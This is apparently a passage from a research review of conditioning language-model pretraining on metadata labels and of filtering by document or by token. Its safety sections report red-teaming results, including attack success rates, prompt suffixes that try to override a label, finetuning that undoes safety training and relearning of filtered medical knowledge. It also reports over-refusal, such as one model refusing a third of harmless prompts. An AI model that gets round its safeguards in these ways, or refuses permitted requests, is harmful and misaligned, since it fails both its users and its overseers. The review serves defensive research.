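Fan and colleagues compared several labels in both positions. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared them with a standard model trained on 100 billion tokens. The labels were:

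- the page's full web address
- a quality score, either coarse (3, 4 or 5) or fine (a two-digit number from 25 to 50)
- the page's topic and format, either coarse (24 categories of each) or fine (free phrases from a language model, such as "healthy cooking, personal blog")

The researchers enclosed each label in special markers and left the label out of 10 percent of sequences. They then tested the models on nine benchmarks without providing labels. Models trained with labels in front received an empty pair of markers before each question, and the others received only the question.

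| Label in training | Label before the text | Label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 | not tested |

With a web address or a fine quality score in front, the model matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens. It took 80 billion tokens with a fine topic and format in front, or with either of the best labels at the end, which were the fine topic and format and the coarse quality score. In these runs, a one-point gain at the end of training corresponds to a large saving in tokens because scores rise slowly late in training.

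The gains also varied by test. Putting a web address in front of each document raised the score on an easy science test from 68.6 to 71.7 but made no difference on a test of social reasoning. The researchers trained three models for each label that beat standard training, so those averages are more reliable than single runs, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points still mean little.

### Why coarse labels in front did nothing

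Fan and colleagues suggest that finer labels help a model represent the important features of a text. To test this, they trained small classifiers to identify a document's topic from a model's internal values. The classifiers did better on models trained with coarse labels than on the standard model, and slightly better still on models trained with fine labels. But coarse labels didn't improve benchmark scores, so representing topic more clearly isn't enough to improve them.

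Redundancy between the label and the text may partly explain the result. A few sentences are often enough to show that a page is a cooking blog, and after that a coarse label adds little. The three-level quality score can reduce an ideal model's total loss on a document by at most about 1.1 nats on average.

The number of possible labels can't fully explain which labels helped. The fine quality score gave a gain with only 26 possible values, while the coarse topics and formats gave none with 576 combinations. It may matter more whether a label distinguishes documents in a way the model would otherwise be slow to learn, but the experiment did not test this directly.

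### A condition in front, an exercise at the end

A label in front serves as context for every token of the text, while a label at the end adds one more prediction to the loss:

−log p(label | x₁, …, xₙ)

To predict a label at the end of a document, the model has to carry enough information about the text to that point. Predicting the label is therefore practice in summarizing the document. The model also can't become dependent on the label, because it never has the label while it predicts the text.

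This difference helps explain why the position of the quality score determined which version worked better. Only the coarse score helped when placed at the end. The model given fine scores learned to predict both digits accurately, although Fan and colleagues had expected that it could just learn the first, which would have made the two tasks about equally hard. Quality was slightly easier to predict from this model's internal values than from those of the model trained with coarse scores, but topic was harder to predict, especially in the early layers. The researchers suspect that learning to predict the fine scores took capacity away from other skills.

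The benefits of helpful labels did not add up when the labels were combined. Placing a web address and a fine-grained quality score together at the front of each document sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. Placing a web address at the front and a coarse quality score at the end of the document did no better than the address alone.

### The part of a web address that helps

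On a sample of 100 documents, the model paid most of its attention to the "https://" at the start of the address, which is the same for almost every page. Fan and colleagues then trained models with only one part of the address:

| Part of the address in front | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Site name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 47.2 |
| Ending, such as /wiki/Metadata | 46.9 |
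| "https://" | 46.6 |

The part of the address that received the most attention, an attention sink, gave no gain on its own. The benefit came from the site name and the ending, which received little attention, and the model needed both to do as well as it did with the full address.

Training loss did not predict benchmark gains either. The ending of the address alone lowered the loss almost as fast as the full address, probably because the ending often summarizes the page and the model could copy words from it. But it raised benchmark scores by only 0.2 points. Other labels improved benchmark scores without visibly changing the training loss.

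The effect of the five blank tokens is harder to explain. They were the same for every document and so carried no information about it, but they still raised the average to 47.1, while an empty pair of markers did not raise it. Because the blank tokens came first, causal attention also kept them from storing anything about the text. However, later tokens attended to them differently depending on the document, and attended much less to one of the five in high-quality documents. A model can apparently use such tokens to sort documents by quality on its own. Some of the benefit of a real label may therefore come from having extra tokens to attend to, so a higher benchmark score does not prove that the label's meaning influenced how the model processed the text.

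### How much text the prompt supplies

Higuchi and colleagues trained models on artificial languages and found that training with full labels left a model unable to complete a sentence from its first five tokens. They also trained models with partial labels, which gave only one or three of the five choices that set a sentence's grammar. The table shows how often each model produced a grammatical sentence when tested without a label.

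| Choices given by the label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Partial labels improved performance on longer prompts by about two to seven points. Full labels did not clearly help at any prompt length and seriously hurt performance on five-token prompts. A label with three choices cut the success rate from 81 to 7 percent on five-token prompts but raised it from 83 to 88 percent on ten-token prompts, so the same label could look harmful or helpful in a benchmark that used only one prompt length.

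Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same decomposition as Castillo and colleagues. Without a label, a model must infer the label from the text and predict the text given that label. Labelled examples train the second skill but not the first. When the prompt is long, the model can easily infer the grammar and so benefits from its better prediction, but when the prompt is short, it fails to infer the grammar.

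Classifiers trained on the models' activations support this account. Given five tokens, they could identify the grammar in the model trained without labels, but did little better than chance in the models trained with three or five choices. By 50 or 100 tokens, most of this gap had disappeared.

The loss without labels showed none of this, even at the fifth token, where it differed by only 0.0001 among the four models. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the better and worse skills cancel out on average. Completing a sentence is also a stricter test than predicting one token, because a single error makes the whole sentence ungrammatical.

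Prompt length may reconcile these results with those of Fan and colleagues, who found that more specific labels worked better. Benchmark questions usually contain enough words to make their subject clear, which puts them closer to the right-hand columns of the table. The classifiers in the web experiments also used the model's internal values from as late as the 100th token, by which point the models in the artificial languages had largely recovered. This explanation is tentative because English tokens and artificial ones are not directly comparable.

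Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that give much more information than a typical prompt would. This matters in practice for a chatbot that has to answer questions of five or six words.

### Quality words and critiques

A label can also contain a judgement of the document. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each document on five criteria, including expertise and factual accuracy, and write a critique of one or two sentences. In most experiments they put only a quality word, chosen from a five-step scale from "low" to "high", before the document. At test time they put a quality word or critique before each question to ask for output of that kind.

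They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. They labeled only two collections of math and code, about 15 percent of the source data. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 with standard training to 48.7 with labels. Most of the gain came from math and code. The score on grade-school math problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2, while the score on one science test fell by two points.

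When the researchers continued training an existing model on math or code, the model also reached the same scores with up to 2.8 times less compute if the data was labelled, including the compute used to produce the labels. Gains were smaller in later finetuning on selected conversations, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on average. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of quality in such data.

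Labels also helped a larger model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, though they didn't always raise its scores. Before the extra math training, it scored 92.1 on the grade-school problems. Its score fell to 78.3 after standard training on the new data, and to 87.5 after labelled training. On one of the two code tests, labelled training raised the starting model's score by 11 points.

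### When the label is missing from the prompt

A separate run shows how much depends on the label at test time. It started from a model trained on 95 billion tokens and continued on the same mixture of data:

| Training | Label in the test prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best quality word, or none | 46.8 |
| Quality words | None | 46.8 |
| Quality words | "low" | 46.6 |
| Quality words | "medium-low" | 50.4 |
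| Quality words | "medium" | 52.2 |
| Quality words | "medium-high" | 53.1 |
| Quality words | "high" | 51.7 |
| Standard | Best critique, or none | 49.6 |
| Critiques | Best critique | 55.7 |

Without a label in the prompt, the model trained on labelled documents did no better than the standard one. It gained 6.3 points only when the prompt included a suitable word. Critiques raised the average further but lowered the score on a harder math test from 51.6 to 46.5.

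The researchers chose the critiques by trying 50 candidates on the benchmarks themselves. They did the same for the standard model, which keeps the comparison fair, but both scores may be somewhat higher than a user could expect from a critique chosen in advance.

Scores did not simply rise with the quality named in the label either. On one coding test, the model scored 52.1 without a label and 61.5 with "low", slightly more than with "high". Because only math and code documents had labels, any label may have led the model to continue as in those documents. But on the grade-school problems, "low" reduced the score from 30.9 to 21.2, so the word's meaning mattered there.

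The label also had unintended effects. With "high", the model gave functions longer and more descriptive names. The original coding test called each function by a fixed name, so these functions failed, and Cui and colleagues had to add the expected name to the prompt. A model learns whatever text usually follows a label, including features unrelated to quality.

Fan and colleagues found a smaller gain from a web address, but it persisted when the label was empty. The training data may partly explain this. Fan and colleagues left the label out of some sequences, and Gao and colleagues finished training without labels, so both sets of models trained on similar text with and without one. Cui and colleagues, however, labelled every document in the two chosen collections. Their model also saw plenty of unlabelled text, but from other sources.

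Given the equation for the two sources, the missing gain seems less surprising than the gain that remains with an empty label. With no label, an ideal model predicts a mixture of high-quality and low-quality text, weighted by how likely each is. An ordinary model trained on the same data learns the same mixture. Labels let the model select one part of that mixture, so the benefit should disappear when no label is given. The gain that remains needs another explanation, such as better internal representations or more stable training. Fan and colleagues found some evidence of both but reached no firm conclusion.

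### Answers that change with the label

General benchmarks don't test whether a model connects a label with particular facts, because their answers are the same whatever the label. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built a test whose answers depend on location. One question asks which agency releases census numbers, and the answer is different in each country.

They trained models on news articles, with or without a label at the top giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions, each under two locations, and counted how often the model's preference between the two answers changed in the right direction. With the location in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without labels switched correctly in 21.4 percent of pairs. Training with labels raised this to 24.1 percent. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 6.0 to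 7.8 percent.

Most of the switching therefore came from stating the location in the prompt. The labels in training added only two or three points, and each figure comes from a single trained model. That increase is still more direct evidence that the model had linked the label to the content than a benchmark average would be.

The web address alone provided most of the improvement in predicting news text, and adding the country or continent changed little. This fits the finding that specific labels work better, although an address often includes the country too. Labels also couldn't make up for missing content, since leaving one continent out of the training data made predictions for its news worse whichever label the researchers used.

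### Reach within a document

These scores don't measure how far into a document a label's influence extends. Benchmark questions are short and have no position in a training document. They can show that labels helped the model overall, but the benefit may have come entirely from the first few sentences of each document.

In one hypothetical model, a label on a 2,000-token document lowers the loss by 0.4 on each of the first 100 tokens and has no effect after that. In another, the label lowers the loss by 0.02 on every token. The average reduction is 0.02 in both models, but the label affects only 5 percent of the tokens in the first and all of them in the second.

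A measurement at each position would tell them apart:

gain at position i = average of [log p(xᵢ | label, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

A fair comparison also needs a model that has trained on documents without labels, or the second term will be too low. Even then, the comparison would measure only how the model uses a label in its context. To find out whether a label changes what a model learns from the end of a document, researchers would have to test the model on facts from different depths in the document, without the label in the prompt.

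Web pages are poorly suited to testing for long-distance effects because most of them are short. Freeburg gives a median length of 244 tokens for one web corpus, compared with 77,297 for a corpus of books. Even the last sentence of a 244-token page is only about 200 tokens from a label at the top. Long pages contribute more text than the median suggests, but the averages still mix them with many short ones.

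Fan and colleagues also copied the label into each window of a long document so that the model would not train on later windows as unlabelled text. No text is therefore more than one window from its label, so these runs can't show what happens over longer distances.

StepFun has since used document labels on a much larger scale. Its technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), describes a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable label that gave its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict the label. The developers then masked the loss on the label, hypothesizing that the model had already learned to use it. The model's benchmark scores reflect many design choices, so they don't isolate the labels' contribution.

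Its design also limits how directly a label can influence distant text. In 33 of its 45 layers, each token attends only to the latest 512 tokens. A token 2,000 positions after the label can attend to it directly only in the other 12 layers, and otherwise gets the label's information through the tokens in between.

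## Pretraining with labels inside the document

A developer can bring labels closer to their content by labelling small parts of a document separately. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a token meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, whereas earlier work on conditional training had usually labelled whole documents. They found that labelling sentences worked "substantially better", but gave no figures for the comparison.

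### A label before every sentence

Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from objectionable text without imitating it. Their method had four steps:

1. Split each document into segments, which were sentences in ordinary text and lines in computer code.
2. Score each segment automatically. Put "good" before it if the score reaches a threshold, and "bad" if it doesn't.
3. Train the model on the whole sequence, including the labels.
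4. Start with "good" when generating text.

If cᵢ is the label of segment xᵢ, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | earlier text) + log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, earlier text)]

where the earlier text includes its labels. The first term trains the model to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad. The second trains it to predict a segment that fits the label.

The researchers tested the method on offensive language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with labels.

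They also tried filtering, which dropped documents with low average scores and repeated the remaining ones to reach the same number of tokens. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text on every task, and it beat labels on code style. They measured general ability mainly by how close the model's predictions stayed to GPT-3's, and filtering did worse on this measure than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Labels balanced the two goals well on all three tasks, though filtering did better on a test of writing working code.

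Distance may partly explain why sentence labels worked better than document labels. The text documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, but the researchers' GPT-2 architecture has a context window of 1,024 tokens, so a single label at the top would often have been in a different window from much of its document. Sentence labels are also more accurate, because a mostly polite page can contain one insult, and the comparison doesn't separate this advantage from the effect of distance.

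The way the researchers generated text gives a small hint about how far a label's influence reaches. For offensive language and personal information, they put one "good" label at the start and blocked the model from producing more, so later sentences in the samples, which ran up to 128 tokens, had no label of their own. The scores still stayed low. The label may have influenced several sentences, or it may have influenced only the first, since a polite opening makes a polite continuation more likely.

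Over ten rounds of automated search for harmful prompts, the models trained with labels produced much less offensive text and personal information than standard models. But their scores for such output kept rising without clearly leveling off, so the labels did not make the models safe against deliberate attack.

### Later versions of segment labels

Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Later researchers have changed what the labels contain and where they go.

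Castillo and colleagues replaced the two labels with a vocabulary of 844 features that describe the meaning of a text. They divided documents into segments of about 256 tokens and, for each segment, listed some features it had and some it lacked. A separate part of the model, an encoder, reads this list. Every token in the segment can attend directly to the encoder's output, but the text can't change that output. They also spliced training documents so that earlier text would predict later text less well, which made the model rely more on the labels.

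Another experiment tested whether text in the prompt could override a label. When another language model wrote suffixes designed to remove a requested concept from the answers, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 92 percent of its original concept score. Qwen2.5-3B, which received the request as an ordinary instruction, kept 26 percent. A Pythia model finetuned to follow such instructions kept 85 percent. Stronger attacks, which directly optimized the model's input, reduced the Pythia model's score to between 33 and 42 percent of its original value, while the model with the encoder kept at least 81 percent.

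*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead puts a label after each segment. A 0.6-billion-parameter classifier marks the segment as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. An end-of-text token follows each unsafe label so the model learns to stop there. Because the labels come after the text, they train the model to judge what it has just read or written. Finetuning uses the same format.

### A warning scattered through unsafe text

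In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a special token to mark potentially unsafe content. They inserted it into each text their classifiers flagged, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of the text's length, and never put it in safe text.

At this rate the tags are about 20 tokens apart on average, so a 500-token passage has about 25 of them, and a 50-token stretch has an 8 percent chance of containing none. Because the tag never appears in safe text, the first one shows that the passage is unsafe. Later copies would give an ideal model no more information about this, but a real model may benefit from having a tag nearby.

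The model also learns to predict the tag. For an ideal model, the probability that the next token is a tag would be

p(tag | text so far) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far)

The tag's probability therefore works as a running estimate of harm. The researchers used it in SafeBeam, a method that develops several possible answers at once. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Scattering the tags through a document keeps them close to the text they label, and it also teaches the model to predict the tag in the middle of an answer, which a single tag at the top would not do.

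Maini and colleagues compared tags at 3, 5 and 10 percent of positions, or about 33, 20 and 10 tokens apart. The 5 percent version had the lowest attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, but they did not give the rates for the three versions. The ablation section includes no version with a single tag at the top of the document. The comparison therefore tests tag density, and all three versions keep a tag within a few dozen tokens of most of the text.

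They also compared a model pretrained with tags to one given tags only in finetuning. They then trained both further on harmless grade-school math problems, because such training can undo safety training. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time against the model pretrained with tags and about 30 percent against the other.

Tags may account for only part of this difference. The paper describes the second model's pretraining as "standard", a term it uses elsewhere for training on raw web data. The first model's data probably also included rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons. Without tags, those additions reduced the attack success rate from 38.8 to 20.0 percent. If the first model's data did include them, the tags and SafeBeam together contributed about 12 percentage points.

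Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests when they ran their own test on SafeLM. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) retested the model and found that it refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts. When SafeLM's base model was given that paper's finetuning instead, refusals fell to 17.3 percent, but attacks succeeded more often.

### Rewriting that keeps each sentence safe

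Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web pages as lessons, podcasts and conversations. They instructed it to make every sentence safe when read in isolation and to explain, immediately before or after mentioning a sensitive idea, why the idea was sensitive. For example, the model turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

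The researchers arrived at this rule by trial and error. Their early instructions asked for an introductory note or disclaimer at the start. The first results left out important details, and later ones were wordy and still missed key points. Asking for a teacher's script in which each line was safe by itself worked better. But they judged these instructions by the quality of the rewritten text, and did not train models to compare an opening disclaimer with explanations beside each sensitive idea.

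Adding the rewritten text helped overall. After the same further training on math, attacks succeeded 43.8 percent of the time against a model trained only on the safest pages and 33.6 percent of the time against one also trained on rewritten pages. This drop combines the effect of local explanations with the effect of learning about harmful subjects at all.

The sentence rule removes the problem of distance in a different way from a tag. If a training window cuts a rewritten page in two, each half still contains its own explanations. But the rule can't preserve the original wording, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants a model to know exactly what an unreliable source wrote.

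### When to start

Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked best when used from the beginning of training. On personal information, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 for unwanted text. Models that began with standard training scored 0.0018 when labels were added for the second half and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. Part of the gap may come from the switch to labels, because adding the label tokens to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of finetuning, a third of the shorter finetuning run.

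Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested Maini and colleagues' measures more directly. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model started with safe text only, then switched to data with the safety measures after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout. The best starting point depended on the test:

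| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, before or after instruction training | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after further training on math | About 20%, with 0% also doing well |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against optimized attack strings | 20% or 60% |
| Telling safe from unsafe text by the model's internal values | 0% |

The results for SafeBeam and the model's internal values are the most relevant to tags. SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and starting early gives the model more practice at this. A simple classifier using the internal values separated safe from unsafe text better when the measures began earlier, and the effect was stronger when the measures included tags. Ordinary generation doesn't use the tag's probability, so its results are more informative about the rewritten text and refusals.

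Starting early did not harm general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2 percent for the earliest start, 36.7 and 35.6 percent for the later ones, and 36.1 percent for safe text only. With SafeBeam, starting earlier led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful.

An earlier start also means more safety data, about 480 billion tokens of the new mixture for a 20 percent start and 240 billion for a 60 percent start. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data did not always make a model safer, so quantity can't fully explain the results. The reported variation for ordinary generation comes from repeated sampling, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they retrained the models.

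Other studies disagree about timing, though they add documents or comments instead of tags. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), documents about how AI systems behave changed a base model's behaviour most when they appeared only in the last 9 percent or last 1 percent of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which inserts first-person reflections into documents, found that the advantage of starting at the beginning rather than in midtraining grew with the pretraining budget, especially on harder tests. Neither result is enough to set a rule for tags, because a model has to learn what an invented tag means but can already read documents and comments in ordinary language.

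### Descriptions before each paragraph

Labels inside documents can serve purposes other than safety. Springer, Advani and colleagues used them to keep a model's answers varied in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). Finetuning on conversations often makes a model repeat the same few ideas. If asked for many stories, it may reuse similar characters and places.

The researchers split pretraining documents at blank lines and had a language model describe each chunk with short tags, such as its topic, location and the people in it. They put the tags before the chunk:

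tags₁, chunk₁, tags₂, chunk₂, …

The model learned to predict the next chunk's tags from the preceding text, and then the chunk from its tags. In finetuning, the tags came between the user's request and the answer and did not count toward the loss. Given a request, the finished model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

If x is the request, z the tags and y the answer, the method aims for

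p(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here R is the wide range of subjects learned in pretraining, and Q is the way of answering learned in finetuning. Ordinary finetuning changes both. Masking the loss on the tags removes the direct pressure to narrow R, but changes to shared weights can still affect R.

The researchers tested models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. They had each model write many stories that began "Once upon a time" and scored the variety of subjects, characters, places and other features. A higher score means more variety.

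| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining, before finetuning | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard pretraining and finetuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tags in pretraining and finetuning | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Same as above, but no tags when writing | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At 2.5 billion parameters, tags restored about 85 percent of the variety that standard finetuning had removed. The table's figures work out to 73 and 56 percent at the smaller sizes, so the benefit did not grow steadily with size. Adding tags only in finetuning produced about as much variety as standard finetuning, so the model had to learn the wide range of tags in pretraining.

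The last row shows how much the effect depends on having a label in context. When the models skipped the tags, almost all of the added variety disappeared, and the two smaller models did worse than with standard finetuning. Cui and colleagues found a similar dependence with quality words placed before whole documents. Springer and colleagues' model writes its own labels, so the user doesn't have to supply them.

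Tagging each chunk was meant mainly to give the model practice at choosing tags from earlier text, rather than to address distance. The model needs this practice because the tags in a chat have to follow a request. A label at the top of a document can't provide it because no text comes before the label. The experiments did not include models with one set of tags per document, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from placing tags throughout the document.

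### The costs of dense labels

Repeated labels take up space in the training window. If sentences average 25 tokens, a one-token label before each adds 4 percent to a document's length. A 10-token label, such as a short source note, would add 40 percent if placed before every sentence, but only 4 percent if placed before every 250-token paragraph. Khalifa and colleagues' repeated identifiers, which were long compared with the sentences, added about 80 percent.

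Springer and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so their tags replaced ordinary text. Average scores on nine benchmarks were still within 1.4 points of the standard models' scores. The 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.4 percent on grade-school math, compared with 35.4 percent for the standard version.

Producing the labels can take more compute than training on them. Springer and colleagues needed about three days on eight H100 chips to tag their corpus, and about two days on the same hardware to pretrain their largest model. They could reuse the tags for models of any size, so labelling would take a smaller share of the compute for a larger model. Castillo and colleagues used 5 to 10 percent of their compute on labels because they repeated a small dataset nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much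 compute as the pretraining run. Smaller segments would also have required more memory and training time. A simple good or bad label takes much less compute because a small classifier can assign it.

Labels also make training text unlike the text that people write. Korbak and colleagues left 1 percent of sentences unlabelled at random, which slightly improved general ability with almost no loss of safety. They also had to block labels during generation or remove them afterwards. Maini and colleagues' tags can interrupt a sentence or even a name. Because their positions are random, no model can predict exactly where they will appear. At a density of 5 percent, this adds about 0.2 nats of unavoidable loss per token of unsafe text:

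−0.05 · ln 0.05 − 0.95 · ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20

This doesn't necessarily make the model worse, but it adds noise to training that labels at sentence boundaries would largely avoid.

Short spans can also be hard to label correctly. A scorer given only "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1911" can't account for a next sentence that calls the date a myth. Korbak and colleagues note that whether a line of Python breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it. But their toxicity scorer suited single sentences better than whole documents, because it was trained mainly on short comments.

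More context does not guarantee a correct score either. In Maini and colleagues' tests, one language model gave an article about robotic sunglasses a high danger score for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", apparently because of a joke about the sun. Another flagged Christmas worksheets for illegal activity. The researchers used a different pair of classifiers for the final labels and took the higher of the two scores, which caught more harmful text but also flagged more harmless text.

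One of those classifiers splits long texts into chunks and keeps the highest score, so longer harmless texts are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless chunks, independently of one another, it would flag about 18 percent of harmless documents with ten chunks. Labelling each chunk separately would limit each error to its own chunk.

The harm from a tagging error depends on the tag's purpose. Springer and colleagues argue that occasional wrong tags do little damage because their method depends more on the variety of tags than on the accuracy of each one. But a safety tag on harmless text teaches the model to treat that kind of text as dangerous, and a missing tag lets harmful text pass as safe.

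## Filtering by document and by token

In filtering, a classifier labels unwanted text and the training pipeline leaves that text out. The model never reads the labels, so the developer, not attention, determines how much text each label affects. Comparing filters that drop whole documents with filters that drop single tokens therefore tests how much text one label should cover, without any effect from the distance between the label and the text.

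Developers use both kinds of filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filters that remove some unwanted content from the pretraining data and redact other content, such as sensitive personal information.

### How medical text is spread across documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering by document with filtering by token. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving everything else, including the neighbouring field of biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which their models were too small to show in tests. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

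Medical text was scattered across documents. Their classifier found no medical tokens in about 23 percent of documents, up to a tenth in 40 percent, and more than a tenth in 37 percent. A document filter has to either keep the small medical passages or discard the ordinary text around them. It also discards ordinary text from the documents it correctly flags. Their document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

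Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, partly because even short passages can affect what a model learns. They give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. They also cite estimates of single tokens' influence, which vary widely within a document.

### Masking a token or hiding it

Let mᵢ be 1 if the filter marks token i and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is then

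L = −Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A document filter gives every token in a document the same m, while a token filter sets m separately for each token. Rathi and Radford tested two versions of token filtering. Loss masking follows the formula and leaves the marked tokens in the model's input. Removal also replaces each marked token with a special "hidden" token, which keeps the medical words out of the input but leaves gaps in the text.

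A model can still learn a good deal from text whose loss is masked. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of them from Reddit documents with toxic content. In one run they masked the loss on sentences that a classifier scored as toxic or possibly toxic. A simple classifier recognised toxic comments better from this model's internal values than from those of a model trained on every token. The masked model also generated significantly less toxic text.

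Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the model must have learned recognition from text it was never trained to predict. The model can lower its loss on a harmless sentence by using the insult that precedes it, so training encourages it to do so. For the same reason, *Surprise Masking* (2026), which applies loss masking to private data, cautions that the method does not formally guarantee privacy.

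### Trade-offs and scale

To compare the filters fairly, Rathi and Radford varied how much each one removed, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. At the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers than the document-filtered models. Token filtering therefore removed as much medical knowledge while preserving more knowledge of biology.

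They measured the effect of scale by finding how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. In this kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as one with 330 million.

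The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale for both methods. But the two slowdowns were measured with each filter set at its classifier's best balance between missed and wrongly flagged text, so the filters were not matched for the harm they did to other subjects. The 521-million-parameter comparison is better evidence of the trade-off.

Among the largest models, all the filtered ones scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. In free answers to health questions, token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of their answers attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

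### Relearning and refusing

Rathi and Radford also tested how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by finetuning on medical papers. For comparison, they applied unlearning to an unfiltered model, finetuning it to scramble its internal representations of the subject. In a separate test, they trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The table gives results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models.

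| Filter | Medical text needed to relearn, relative to unlearning | Refusals of new health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times | Only slightly more common than refusals of ordinary requests |
| Tokens, loss masking | 3 times | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model |
| Tokens, removal | 13 times | About twice as many as the unfiltered model |

The refusal results are surprising because recognising questions about a subject might seem to require some knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A document filter leaves medical words in the documents it keeps, which may make the two harder to tell apart.

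This explanation also predicts a weakness, which the researchers found in their smallest models. Token filtering made those models much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions but would struggle to make it refuse only some of them.

### A second comparison

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the relearning test with models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters. Token-filtered models needed 1.26 times as much medical text to relearn as document-filtered ones at the smallest size and 2.16 times as much at the largest. Rathi and Radford's figures for removal imply a ratio of almost 9.

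A broader document filter may explain much of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi's filter cut a fifth of all tokens and caught 99 percent of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. Their token filter also did more damage, raising the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01 at the largest size, compared with 0.44 for the document filter. The comparison therefore confirms that token filtering is harder to undo, but not that it offers a better trade-off. A determined attacker could still undo either filter, using about 230,000 tokens of medical text for the token filter and 100,000 for the document filter.

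In other runs, Glarou and Jaggi used the most medical of the removed documents as negative examples, periodically training the model to predict them less well. At 113 million parameters, when they did this with whole documents, relearning took 3.05 times as much text as after filtering alone. When they used only the medical tokens, it took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much, but biology performance suffered less. About 70 percent of the tokens in these documents were medical, so labeling individual tokens could correct little. They also suspect that errors in the token labels made the token-level method less effective.

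### Training a token classifier from coarse labels

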